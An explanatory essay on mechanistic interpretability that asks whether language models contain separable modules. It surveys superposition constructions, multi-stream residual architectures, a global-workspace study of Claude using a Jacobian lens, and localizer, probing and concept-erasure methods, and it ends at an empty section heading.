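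Other constructions have different limits. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) add error-correcting layers, which allow a deep network of width $d$ to emulate a logical circuit of width about $d^{1.5}$. For 4,096 neurons that is about 262,000, again ignoring logarithmic factors. *Ping pong computation in superposition* describes a construction with no noise, but it handles only one active circuit at a time. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) prove lower bounds as well as upper bounds, so some limits remain however the weights are arranged.

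### A test with hand-set weights

*Rotations in Superposition* describes an experiment with the corrected construction. The researchers set the weights of a network with 1,000 neurons per layer by hand to contain 557 modules of four neurons each. Only 250 modules would have fit if none had shared neurons. Each module had to rotate a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle once per layer while an on/off signal was on. A step function restored the signal to exactly 0 or 1 at every layer if the error was below 0.25.

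The network worked for a few layers. On average, active modules beat a constant guess for the first three of five rotations, or the first four when only one module was active. Some modules failed sooner. All 557 beat the constant guess for two rotations when active one at a time, but for only one rotation when two were active. With three active, at least one module failed on the first rotation.

The failures spread because the noise eventually exceeded what the step function could remove. Modules that should have stayed inactive switched on and added more noise, which switched on others. The researchers call this a "seizure". They think better error correction could keep the computation stable for more layers, but that fitting in many more independent modules would be very difficult.

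In the comments, one of the researchers says that the construction works when $T(d/D)^2$ is below about 0.004. That limits this network to 250 modules, the same number that would fit without sharing neurons. If the same threshold holds for other sizes, sharing neurons fits more modules only when a layer is more than 250 times as wide as a module. Mistral-7B has 14,336 neurons per layer, so a module would have to use fewer than 57 of them. This is a rough estimate from a single construction, but it suggests that small circuits can share neurons, while large modules need mostly their own.

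Sharing neurons wouldn't necessarily hide a module from ablation either. In the 1,000-neuron network, each module uses 24 neurons per layer, six copies of each of its four. Removing those 24 would destroy the module. Under the rules for assigning neurons, about 75 other modules would lose four of their 24, and nearly 500 would lose none. The damage would therefore be selective, even though every neuron serves about 13 modules.

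### Coupling through normalisation and attention

These constructions leave out normalisation and attention, both of which can connect modules that are otherwise perpendicular.

Normalisation divides by the stream's overall size, so A can affect B even if the isolation condition holds exactly. If A's output raises the stream's length from 10 to 20, everything B reads is half as large. Any neurons in B that respond only above a threshold may then stop responding.

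The effect is weak unless A writes a large vector. The squares of perpendicular lengths add, so A would have to write a vector of length 17.3 to double the stream's length from 10 to 20. A vector of length 3 would raise it only to 10.4 and reduce B's input by about 4 per cent. Normalisation also multiplies all of B's inputs by the same factor, so A can change their size this way but can't convey which French noun it has detected. An experimenter who ablates A could still mistake this rescaling for a real dependence of B on A.

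Attention can connect modules more closely, because a head can read from one set of directions and write to another. If it reads from A's subspace at "keys" and writes into B's subspace at "table", it moves information from A to B, even if no MLP layer does. A head can also use A's features to choose a position and then copy B's features from there. Because a head's attention weights sum to one, anything in A that increases its attention to one word reduces its attention to the others.

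Having many positions helps keep modules separate, because the interference formula counts only the features active at one position. In "She paid 40 francs and said *merci*", the number and the French word have separate streams, so the modules that handle them don't have to share space until an attention head brings their results into the same stream.

Something must also determine which modules are active. In the rotation experiment, the input specified the active modules, and they stayed the same throughout. The researchers expect that in real networks this depends on earlier computation. A commenter on *Rotations in Superposition* argued that by the end of its first layer, GPT-2 Small has a summary of the preceding text, including its topic and formality, which could be enough to switch off many irrelevant circuits.

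### Whether training finds such arrangements

All this shows that a network with separate modules and a shared stream can exist, but gradient descent might never produce one. Bushnaq and Mendel say they chose their construction because it is easy to prove things about, and that real networks probably work differently. They also say nobody knows whether real data is sparse enough to encourage such a construction.

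Small trained networks give mixed evidence. *Compressed Computation* (2025) notes that the theoretical constructions generally rely on sparse weights, with most connections at or near zero, but reports dense circuits in a toy model that computes the logical AND of its inputs. The number of layers may explain the difference. In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, inactive modules feed back noise only from the second layer onwards, so a network with one layer of computation doesn't need to suppress it. One of the post's authors trained such one-layer networks and found no sparse connections. When she added noise to the inputs, to imitate what a later layer would receive, the connections became sparse. She calls the result preliminary and says the loss function was probably wrong for encouraging superposition.

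If the result holds up, it supports the case for separate modules. In a deep network that computes in superposition, any connection that passes a signal also passes noise, so each circuit would have to use only a small share of the neurons. An experimenter could then remove a circuit's neurons with limited effect on the rest of the network.

Real models may also hold fewer independent circuits than the theory allows. Lucius Bushnaq has been splitting the weights of models such as GPT-2 Small into simple independent pieces, and in *Rotations in Superposition* he reports that he rarely finds more pieces than there are neurons in a layer. The theoretical limit is closer to the square of that number. The post suggests that many apparently separate abilities may use the same circuit. For example, a model could use the same neurons to retrieve "Paris" whether the prompt asks where the Eiffel Tower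 is or what the capital of France is.

If that is typical, the stream may have enough room to keep most modules nearly perpendicular. But the modules would then correspond to reusable steps, such as retrieving a city, more often than to topics, such as geography or tourism. Only experiments on trained models can settle whether they have separate subspaces for their tasks.

### Several streams in parallel

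Models with several residual streams seem to offer a simpler way to separate modules, since each module could have a stream to itself. *DeepSeek-V4* describes two such models. The smaller keeps four streams of 4,096 numbers for each token and the larger four of 7,168. If the rows of $X_l$ are the streams before layer $l$, the layer updates them by

$$X_{l+1} = M_l X_l + w_l\,F_l(r_l X_l)$$

The read weights $r_l$ combine the streams into a single input for the layer $F_l$, the write weights $w_l$ distribute the layer's output back across the streams, and $M_l$ mixes the streams with one another.

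The isolation condition now has two factors. If component A is in layer $l$ and component B in a later layer $l'$, B receives A's output as

$$\rho\; h\,W_{\text{out}}^A W_{\text{in}}^B, \qquad \rho = r_{l'}\,M_{l'-1}\cdots M_{l+1}\,w_l$$

The number $\rho$ measures how much of A's output reaches B through the streams. B is isolated from A if either $\rho$ or the virtual weights are zero. With perfectly separate streams, $\rho$ could be zero even if A writes in exactly the directions that B reads.

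In *DeepSeek-V4*, however, $\rho$ can't quite reach zero, because the read, write and mixing weights are always positive. The model also normalises all four streams as a single long vector and computes these weights from it, so a change in one stream can alter how a layer reads the others.

Trained models don't appear to use the streams as separate modules. In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) examined small language models with four streams and found that most of the reading and writing went through one of them. That stream also grew larger than the others, and from the fifth layer on it held most of the interpretable features they could find. They think a small early advantage reinforces itself, because a stream that receives more updates grows, contributes more to what later layers read, and receives still more updates.

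The streams in these models start as identical copies, so they have no distinct roles at first. When Alimaskina and colleagues started each stream with a slightly different scaling, the imbalance in size shrank and the models predicted text a little better. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 26.2 to 25.7 in their medium model.

Peng and colleagues found considerable overlap between streams in their ablations. They also looked for pairs in which restoring both streams recovered the model's predictions but restoring either one alone did not, and found none. In one pair, each stream could largely replace the other. In another, restoring one stream undid 82 per cent of the damage and restoring the other undid only 67 per cent, although their representations were rather similar. So the streams differ in importance, but there is little sign that they perform different functions.

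Streams become different if training gives them different jobs. Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, added parallel streams to ModernBERT, a model that turns text into vectors, and trained it to find documents both by matching words and by matching meanings. In one version, the word-matching output read half of the final streams and the meaning-matching output read the other half. In the control, both outputs read the average of all the streams.

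With four streams, the version with separate outputs ranked documents slightly better, averaging 0.453 against 0.441 over 13 collections. Streams with the same goal remained almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, while the similarity between streams with different goals fell to about 0.26 near the end of the network. But the two versions behaved alike through most of the layers.

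The improvement didn't depend on mixing between streams. It remained (0.455 against 0.442) when Agarwal and colleagues retrained both versions with $M_l$ fixed to the identity matrix, a design that *GHC* (2026) calls Identity Hyper-Connections. But the MLP still connected the two groups of streams. In the last layers, it read mainly from the word-matching streams and wrote mainly to the meaning-matching ones, so meaning matching was probably using results from word matching.

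To find out whether the groups are functional modules, one would have to zero each group several layers before the last, where either task could still depend on it, and measure both tasks. After the last layer, each output reads only its own streams, so it would fail without them whether or not the groups are modules.

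## The case for a shared workspace alongside specialised processing

On a third view, many components read and write a small part of the residual stream's contents in a common format, while most processing uses other directions that few components read. Two modules could then meet the isolation condition in their own directions and still pass results to each other through the shared directions.

The idea comes from global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 as an account of conscious thought. Only its claims about architecture matter here. As the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) summarise it in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the brain contains many specialised processors, such as those for vision, language and movement, which work quickly, in parallel and largely in isolation. A workspace connects them. Information that enters the workspace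 is sent to every processor, which the theory calls broadcast. The sight of a red light can then guide a driver's foot, a remark to a passenger and a decision to take another route. The workspace holds very little at once, so items compete to enter.

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported something similar in the company's Claude models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they found a small set of directions that a model uses for many purposes, and a good deal of processing that continues without them. Anthropic also invited outside experts to respond and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

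Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explains why training might produce shared directions. Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model retrieves facts about Jordan when it processes his surname, before the text mentions sport. "Basketball" might later help it name the sport or predict a stadium or team, and the same is true for any other basketball player. With a single direction for "basketball", any component that produces the concept can pass it to any component that uses it. Nanda expects exceptions where only one circuit produces a result and only one other circuit uses it, since those two could rely on a private direction.

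### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues began by looking for directions that dispose a model to say particular words, then tested whether the same directions did anything else. Their method, the Jacobian lens, uses the Jacobian that tells how the final stream at position $t$ and every later position responds to a small change at layer $l$ and position $t$. In any single text, this matrix mixes a direction's general tendency with the use that the text happens to make of it. They therefore averaged it over positions and over a thousand texts of 128 tokens each:

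$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial x^L_{t'}}{\partial x^l_t}\right]$$

If the matrix is laid out so that a small change $\delta$ at layer $l$ changes the final stream by $\delta J_l$ on average, the lens is

$$\text{lens}(x) = \text{softmax}\big(\text{norm}(xJ_l)\,W_U\big)$$

The single matrix $J_l$ thus replaces all the layers after $l$, and the model's own normalisation and unembedding turn its output into a ranking of every token in the vocabulary. Tokens are ranked by how strongly the stream, on average across contexts, disposes the model to produce them now or later. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_l$ and so treats the middle layers as if they already used the final layer's directions.

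When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens ranks "spider" highly in the model's middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

Each token's direction, its J-lens vector, is its column of $J_l W_U$. There are more tokens than dimensions, so the vectors together can span the whole stream. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of all sums of a few J-lens vectors with positive weights, usually no more than 25 vectors. Because this set is not a subspace, an experimenter has to find and remove the active vectors at each position instead of using one fixed projection.

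The lens also misses any concept that has no single token. "Prompt injection", for example, can appear only as two separate words, and a more abstract concept might not appear at all.

### One vector, many uses

If the J-space is a common format, replacing one concept with another should change the result of every operation that uses the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak". They measured how much of the France and China vectors the stream contained at every position across a band of middle layers, then swapped the two amounts and left everything perpendicular to both vectors unchanged. The model then gave China's capital and language.

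The full test used four kinds of concept (countries, months, animals and number words), with four operations for each and 12 swaps per operation, for a total of 192 trials. The answer that fitted the new concept became the model's top prediction in 76 trials, or 40 per cent. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Countries worked best and number words worst. Most failures involved concepts whose vectors were only weakly present in the undisturbed stream, so the model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or represent them there in directions that the lens doesn't find.

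Success in about half the trials is good evidence that several operations can read the same vector, since a random disturbance would hardly ever produce the right answer for a different country. It doesn't show that all of these operations normally read the same vector.

In a stricter test, the researchers examined whether the J-space matters more than other directions that carry the same information. For 90 two-step questions, they derived a direction for the unstated middle step (such as China) without using the lens, by averaging the stream over prompts that implied that step. They split this direction into a part inside the J-space, which typically explained only 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the much larger remainder. When they swapped the remainder while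 holding the concept's J-space content at its original values, the success rate fell to 6 per cent. Most of the remainder's effect had therefore come from later layers converting it into J-space content.

Nanda and two students tried several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. The multilingual tests worked, but those on rhyme planning and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because the model is weaker. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. He suspects that the vectors for France and Paris are related closely enough that replacing one partly replaces the other. In Claude, swapping the middle step took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answer, which is hard to explain by that relationship. The evidence for two-step reasoning is fairly strong in Anthropic's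 models but unconfirmed in others.

### What runs without the workspace

The third view also requires processing that doesn't use the common format. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages whose language was obvious but never named, and replaced the vector for that language with the vector for another across the tokens of the question. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model identified a Spanish passage as French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected when a French sentence interrupted it. "Spanish" was about equally prominent in the lens readout in all these tasks, so its presence there wasn't enough to show whether the model was using it.

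The swap covered only the question, so the passage's streams were intact, and attention heads could have copied "Spanish" from them when the model continued the text. A second experiment avoids this problem by making the change at every position. Claude can continue a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires tracking the number of characters in the line. In 11 passages, the researchers changed any J-lens count in the forties to one in the sixties. The model then answered 65 instead of 46 when asked for the length of a line, and S instead of F when asked for the first letter of that number. But when it continued the text, its line breaks stayed where they were, and number words were almost absent from the lens readout. The character count seems to exist in two forms, one that the model uses to break lines and another that it builds when a question requires it.

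To test the workspace as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues removed the residual stream's components along the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position, across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next words so that the removal would not simply prevent the model from giving its answer. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to almost zero, while most next-word predictions on ordinary text changed much less.

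They then tried 14 tasks:

| Effect of the removal | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none | Multiple-choice questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage (SQuAD), sentiment, judging grammar (CoLA) |
| Below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 | Two-step questions, trivia questions (TriviaQA), analogies, summaries, translation, decoding a Caesar cipher, writing sonnets |
| Smaller with written working than without | School mathematics problems (GSM8K), in two versions |

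Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between flexible reasoning and more automatic processing. But the tasks also differ in the form of the answer. In the five tasks where performance held up, the model chooses a label or an option, or copies words from a passage. In the seven where performance fell most, it has to produce something that the prompt doesn't supply. MMLU and TriviaQA both test factual knowledge, but performance fell only on TriviaQA, and MMLU lists the right answer among the options.

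Performance on the mathematics problems held up better when the model wrote out its working, even though this required more text. This is evidence against the idea that producing text is itself the difficulty. The researchers suggest that the written steps replace intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to keep in the J-space.

Dehaene and Naccache describe a preliminary experiment that keeps the form of the answer constant. The first word of a sequence determines the last (whenever "violin" comes first, "river" comes last), with a varying number of unrelated words in between. Removing J-space content impaired completion across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent. Even with the answer's form held constant, this may just be because a longer gap makes the task easier to disrupt.

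### Layers, capacity and connections

The J-space behaves like a workspace only in a middle band of layers, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. The lens readout is mostly noise before this band and little more than the next word after it. Within the band, the same concepts persist across neighbouring positions.

The early noise could mean that there is no workspace there or that the lens fails so far from the output. To test this without the lens, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, in varying proportions, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the stream changed gradually with the mixture. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. Global workspace theory predicts this all-or-none entry, called ignition, which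 Dehaene and Naccache had found missing from an earlier draft. The result suggests that something changes at that depth, although a network could settle on one country without broadcasting it.

About 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once in the workspace layers, and they account for at most 10 per cent of the stream's variance beyond what random directions would explain. Many active vectors can express one idea, so the number of ideas can be smaller than the number of vectors. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in the readout at any point across all the workspace layers, and one or two in any single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly the whole list of 80 appeared within the first few items, including animals the model had not yet read. However, the lens does not pick up ideas without a token of their own, and Butlin, Shiller,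 Plunkett and Long point out in their commentary that this could make the capacity look smaller than it is.

A common format also needs broad connections. Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into the next MLP layer and measured the size of its output. In the workspace layers, J-lens vectors produced up to about ten times as much output as random directions, while the directions that individual neurons write produced about as much as random ones. J-lens vectors also connected to more neurons.

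Part of this may follow from how the lens works. Butlin and colleagues note that one should expect it to find directions with large internal effects. The Jacobian behind each vector includes the next MLP layer, so the directions this layer amplifies are more likely to stand out. The swap experiments are less open to this objection because they test whether a vector produces the right answer, not just a large effect.

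Some attention heads seem to specialise in copying J-space content between positions. Gurnee and colleagues ranked the heads in the workspace layers by how strongly and accurately their weights copy J-lens vectors, then zeroed the top 1 per cent. In the most affected layers, 67 per cent of the top 25 tokens stayed in the top 25, compared with 86 per cent when random heads in the same layers were removed. The model's top next-word prediction changed at only 5 per cent of positions, against 2 per cent for random heads.

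The effect on one task was much larger. The researchers added a concept's vector to the stream while the model was reading a prompt, then asked the model what they had added. Removing the copying heads cut the model's success rate from 54 to 9 per cent, while removing random heads did not lower it. These heads are the study's best candidate for a functional module, because removing this fixed set of components harms one ability and largely spares ordinary prediction. But they are part of the workspace rather than the specialised processing that is supposed to surround it.

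### Whether the rest consists of modules

Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that processing outside the J-space consists of encapsulated modules. They add that a transformer has no obviously separable input processors. Their experiments could not have shown encapsulated modules, because removing the workspace could harm multi-step reasoning and spare grammar whether the rest of the network was divided into a hundred specialised parts or every remaining component worked on everything.

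Selective damage from removing the workspace is also only half of a double dissociation. The other half would be to remove whatever supports another process, such as line-breaking, and find that multi-step reasoning still works. Even then, the two results would separate the workspace from only that one process, and researchers would still have to show that the other processes are separate from each other.

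The workspace may not be a single system either. Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims of increasing strength: that some representations are widely usable, that these representations form a unified stream with shared mechanisms, and that this stream connects modules and so is a workspace in the theory's full sense. They find strong evidence for the first claim and suggestive but inconclusive evidence for the second. The copying heads would be good evidence of a shared mechanism, but their scores are averages, so each head might handle only part of the J-space.

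The same concept can also have different roles at different depths. In an experiment that Dehaene and Naccache describe, a passage implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and the model had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the France vector from early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the implied country, but when asked for a different one, it wrongly answered "France" about five times as often. Removing the vector from late layers made "France" less likely under both instructions.

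The third claim raises a question about what broadcast would mean in a transformer. In the theory, the workspace broadcasts information to every module, and any processing it doesn't affect directly takes place inside a module that receives the broadcast. If a transformer contains only circuits that overlap to different degrees, some may neither read the J-space nor belong to anything that does. Calling the broadcast "global" would then be an exaggeration, and the J-space would be a format that many circuits share.

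The direction of processing also limits broadcast. Dehaene and Naccache stress that loops in the brain carry workspace content back to the regions that supplied it. In a transformer, content that later layers write to the J-space can return to the early layers only if the model generates a token expressing it and then processes that token as input.

Dehaene and Naccache also propose that the brain's workspace has its own neurons, with long connections across the cortex. Gurnee and colleagues found no such dedicated components apart from the copying heads. The J-space consists of directions, and the same components can write both in those directions and in others. Ablating neurons to look for a French module may therefore remove some shared content along with the French processing, and harm tasks unrelated to French.

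## What differences in activity and successful probes can show

Recording a network's activity takes much less work than damaging it, so most searches for modules start with recordings. A transformer's activity on code differs from its activity on a news article, and a probe can usually identify which of the two the model was processing. Researchers dispute whether such differences mean that different parts of the network processed each kind of text.

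### Ten texts in two OPT models

The 2022 comparison of OPT's activity used four news articles from Vox, three machine-learning papers and three pieces of code. Its author ran them through OPT-125M, which has 12 layers, and OPT-2.7B, which has 32, and recorded vectors at ten positions in each text. If a model had separate machinery for code, vectors from different pieces of code should resemble each other more than they resembled vectors from the news. The measure of resemblance was cosine similarity:

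$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

The author calculated it for every pair of vectors at every layer, once for the attention block's output alone and once for the whole residual stream after the layer.

In OPT-125M, the attention outputs for most positions were very similar in the first layer but had little in common in the middle layers. In the later layers, the outputs for machine-learning papers formed one group and those for Linux kernel extracts formed another. In the last layer, all the outputs became more similar again, especially those for texts of the same kind. The outputs for Vox articles hardly resembled one another. OPT-2.7B behaved similarly. The author found no strong evidence for or against modules, and noted that simple mechanisms, such as heads that continue repeated sequences, might produce the same pattern.

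Single coordinates of the stream were also followed from layer to layer. Coordinate 13 of OPT-2.7B separated the texts clearly, but the stream has over two thousand coordinates, and a few of them will separate ten texts by chance.

In a comment, Lucius Bushnaq suggested testing this more directly by recording which heads and MLP layers are unusually active or inactive for each topic, much as a brain scan shows which regions are active. He said this could find modules for topics but might miss modules for steps of computation. The author replied that the main idea had been to show different topics in different parts of the stream, but that recording the components' activity was probably better. However, in a first look at OPT-125M, single heads had separated the kinds of text no better than whole attention blocks, and most of the visible difference had come from one unusually large coordinate.

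### Why similarity in the stream misleads

Suppose the streams at two positions share a component $s$ of length 10, and each also has a topic component of length 3, $t_1$ for biology and $t_2$ for law. If all three are perpendicular, then

$$\cos(s+t_1,\;s+t_2)=\frac{10^2}{10^2+3^2}\approx 0.92$$

although the topic components have nothing in common. If the experimenter subtracts $s$ first, the similarity is 0. The same two vectors therefore look almost identical or completely unrelated, depending on whether one removes what all texts share.

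A few very large coordinates alone can produce the shared part. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) cites earlier findings that some coordinates are up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. In a stream of 768 numbers, as in OPT-125M, the vectors from two texts would have a cosine similarity of about 0.61 if three coordinates were that large and had the same sign in both vectors, even if the vectors were otherwise unrelated.

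Vocabulary has a similar effect. Two pieces of code contain many of the same brackets and keywords, and the stream starts from the same embedding wherever the same token appears. Near the end of the network, the stream is used to predict the next token, so it also becomes similar at positions with similar continuations. Both effects could group the Linux extracts together even in a network that processes all text with the same components.

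Low similarity can also mislead. A head that copies names adds a vector representing "Anna" to the stream in one text and "Tom" in another. These two outputs may be nearly perpendicular, even though the head performed the same function both times.

Subtracting the average vector and rescaling each coordinate would remove some of these problems. Measuring the components instead of the vector they all write to, as Bushnaq suggests, avoids more of them. But a component can be more active on one kind of text without being necessary for it.

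### A method borrowed from brain scanning

Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas with a localizer, a short experiment that compares activity in two conditions. A person in a scanner reads sentences and then strings of invented words, and the areas that respond more to the sentences count as language areas. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) used the same materials on language models.

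They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded every coordinate of the residual stream at the output of each layer. For each coordinate they calculated

$$t=\frac{\bar a_S-\bar a_N}{\sqrt{s_S^2/240+s_N^2/240}}$$

where $\bar a_S$ and $\bar a_N$ are its average activations on sentences and non-words, and $s_S$ and $s_N$ are the standard deviations. A high $t$ means that the coordinate is consistently more active on sentences. They took the top 1 per cent, about 1,310 coordinates in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and set them to zero.

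The models lost much of their command of language. Given the prompt "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B repeated the word "fool" after losing the selected coordinates, but still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" after losing an equal number chosen at random. On BLiMP, a test in which the model chooses between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, several models' accuracy fell from above 80 per cent to near 50, which is chance.

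AlKhamissi and colleagues repeated the procedure for two other abilities. To find coordinates for demanding reasoning, they compared hard sums with easy ones, and tested the damage on multiple-choice mathematics. To find coordinates for social inference, they compared ten stories about a person's false belief with ten about an outdated photograph or record, then tested the models on questions about where a character thinks an object is. These are the average scores over the ten models in each experiment, calculated from the results for the individual models, in per cent:

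| Test | Intact | Selected 1% removed | Random 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language (three benchmarks) | 73.3 | 44.8 | 70.9 |
| Mathematics | 37.5 | 34.3 | 35.7 |
| Social inference | 64.9 | 60.0 | 60.1 |

Removing the coordinates selected for language impairs performance far more than removing random ones. The difference is small for mathematics, and there is none on average for social inference. However, AlKhamissi and colleagues report specialisation for reasoning in three models and for social inference in four. In Mistral-7B, for example, removing the social coordinates lowered accuracy on false-belief questions from 79 to 64 per cent, while removing random coordinates lowered it to 70 per cent.

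The evidence for reasoning is weaker than they suggest. They expected ablation to reduce accuracy more on harder problems, and cite Phi-3.5-Mini as one of the models that fit. But in their results, Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy fell by 14 percentage points on the easiest problems and by under 5 on the hardest. It had less room to fall on the hardest problems, where it started at 32 per cent and guessing among four answers gives 25. Some other models scored close to chance at every difficulty level, so ablation could not show much.

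### What the language result establishes

The language experiment identifies important parts of the stream, but it doesn't show that they serve only language. To show that, some other ability would have to survive their removal. AlKhamissi and colleagues concede that a model without the selected coordinates can't understand its input and so can't do any task posed in words. A person with damage to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic, but nobody has shown that a comparable ability survives in the model.

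The method also removes coordinates of the residual stream rather than neurons or heads. Zeroing a coordinate erases part of what every earlier component has written, so the damage can't be traced to particular components. Because the stream could be rotated without changing the model's behaviour, we have no strong reason to expect a module's boundary to follow the coordinates.

Hanna and colleagues argue that the very large coordinates could explain the result. Even storing them less precisely can ruin a model, so setting them to zero might break it whatever their function. They also think that comparing activations is likely to pick out these coordinates because they are so large. This second point doesn't quite fit the method, because multiplying a coordinate by 20 also multiplies its standard deviation by 20 and leaves $t$ unchanged. But if a very large coordinate does respond consistently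 to sentences, the localizer will include it, and zeroing it could then cause most of the damage.

The differences between models are compatible with this explanation. Removing 46 coordinates from Gemma-2B lowered its average language score from 70 to 45, while removing 163 from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score from 77 to 75. One could test the explanation by leaving out the largest coordinates, or by comparing the selected ones with random coordinates of equal size.

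Hanna and colleagues instead compared circuits. A circuit here is a small set of connections between components that preserves at least 85 per cent of a model's performance on a task when every other connection carries activations from a different input. They found circuits for ten tasks in five models. Five tasks concerned the form of language, such as verb agreement and the plurals of invented words, and five concerned its use, such as naming capitals or remembering which box contains an apple.

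If models had a single language network, circuits for the form tasks should overlap heavily with one another and little with the rest. The typical overlap, measured as shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit, was 0.15 between two form tasks and 0.11 between a form task and a use task. The form circuits did perform other form tasks better than use tasks, so they may share some mechanism. But each MLP layer counts as one component in this analysis, so two circuits can share a connection and still depend on different neurons.

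### When the most active parts are not the important ones

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) followed up the mixed results for reasoning and social inference in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They tested 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. As well as removing the most active 1 per cent of coordinates and random ones, they removed the least active 1 per cent, which should matter least if activity indicates importance.

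Removing the most active coordinates did not lower performance on any of the six benchmarks significantly more than the controls did. On the mathematics problems, removing the least active coordinates did significantly more harm than removing the most active ones. On all three tests of social inference, removing coordinates selected with arithmetic did more harm than removing those selected with stories about beliefs. Jamaa and colleagues suggest that the materials were too narrow, since they included only addition and subtraction and ten stories of each kind. They may be right, but the earlier claims of social specialisation relied on the same ten pairs of stories.

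*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result from 20 models. Removing the coordinates chosen for social inference generally also impaired understanding of implied meaning, such as irony or hints, and did so more than removing the least active coordinates. This suggests that the two abilities share parts of the model. It is evidence against a module that serves only social inference, but a broader social module remains possible.

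Grammar provides a cleaner example of the gap between activity and importance. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), removing the 1 per cent of units that responded most to a grammatical phenomenon reduced performance on it by 7.6 per cent on average, compared with 1.7 per cent for random units. Activity therefore helped to identify units that matter. But the drop was not significantly larger for phenomena whose units responded most consistently across sets of sentences, so a reliable difference in activity may reveal little about how much the model depends on the units that show it.

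### What a probe proves

A probe combines many activations, so it can detect differences that no single neuron shows. A linear probe gives each class $c$ the score

$$w_c\cdot x+b_c$$

and predicts the class with the highest score. It can succeed even if every neuron is about equally active for every class, because it can add up thousands of tiny differences.

A probe can also score well by learning the task itself, even if the language model doesn't represent the property being tested. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a control task. For example, a researcher might give every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, so that "keys" is always a 3 and "table" always a 1, and train the same kind of probe to predict the labels. Nothing in the language model's training would lead it to represent these labels. If the probe learns them, it is powerful enough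 to memorise a task, and its success on a real linguistic property is weaker evidence that the model represents that property.

Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, adapted the idea to probe for text genre. They had Mistral-7B generate texts, then used GPT-4 Turbo to split them into chunks and label each chunk as instruction, explanation, speech, narrative or code. People then reviewed the labels. The researchers fed the chunks back to Mistral-7B, averaged the activations over each chunk, and trained simple classifiers on the averages. As a control, they did the same with a copy of the network with random weights.

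The best classifier reached an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no errors. On a collection of real web pages in eight categories, including news reports, opinion pieces and personal blogs, the best score was 0.71. Results improved in later layers and were better than with random weights on both datasets. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the probes rely on true representations rather than spurious correlations.

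The control doesn't fully support that conclusion. Activations in a random network still depend on which words are in the text, but the network has never learned which words are related. Training gives "recipe" and "ingredients" more similar representations, for example, which makes instructions easier to recognise from vocabulary alone. The comparison shows that training made genre easier to read from the activations, but not that the model has a representation of genre beyond its representations of words. A classifier given only the word counts of each chunk would be a useful further control.

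### Removing what the probe reads

Concept erasure tests whether the model uses the information that a probe finds. An experimenter removes the relevant directions from the stream, lets the later layers continue from the altered version, and checks whether the output changes. For perpendicular unit directions $u_1,\dots,u_k$, the altered stream is

$$x'=x-\sum_{i=1}^{k}(x\cdot u_i)\,u_i$$

Removing a few directions from a model's activations can stop linear probes from detecting a concept. If every class has the same average activation, a linear probe trained with the usual cross-entropy loss can do no better than guess from how common each class is. Removing the directions in which the class averages differ is therefore enough. With four school subjects, there are at most three such directions, while the residual stream of a model like Mistral-7B has 4,096 dimensions.

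If the model answers biology questions as well as before, it wasn't relying on those directions at that layer. It could still be using the subject in a form that linear probes don't detect, since neurons are nonlinear and can respond to combinations. If its answers get worse, it was using something in those directions, though this might be medical vocabulary rather than the subject itself.

Even a clear effect from erasing the "biology" direction wouldn't show that the model has separate components for biology. A single set of neurons could read both the "biology" and "law" directions and retrieve facts for either subject. Erasure can show that information affects the model's output, but finding out which components use it requires another experiment.

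### Subjects without specialised neurons

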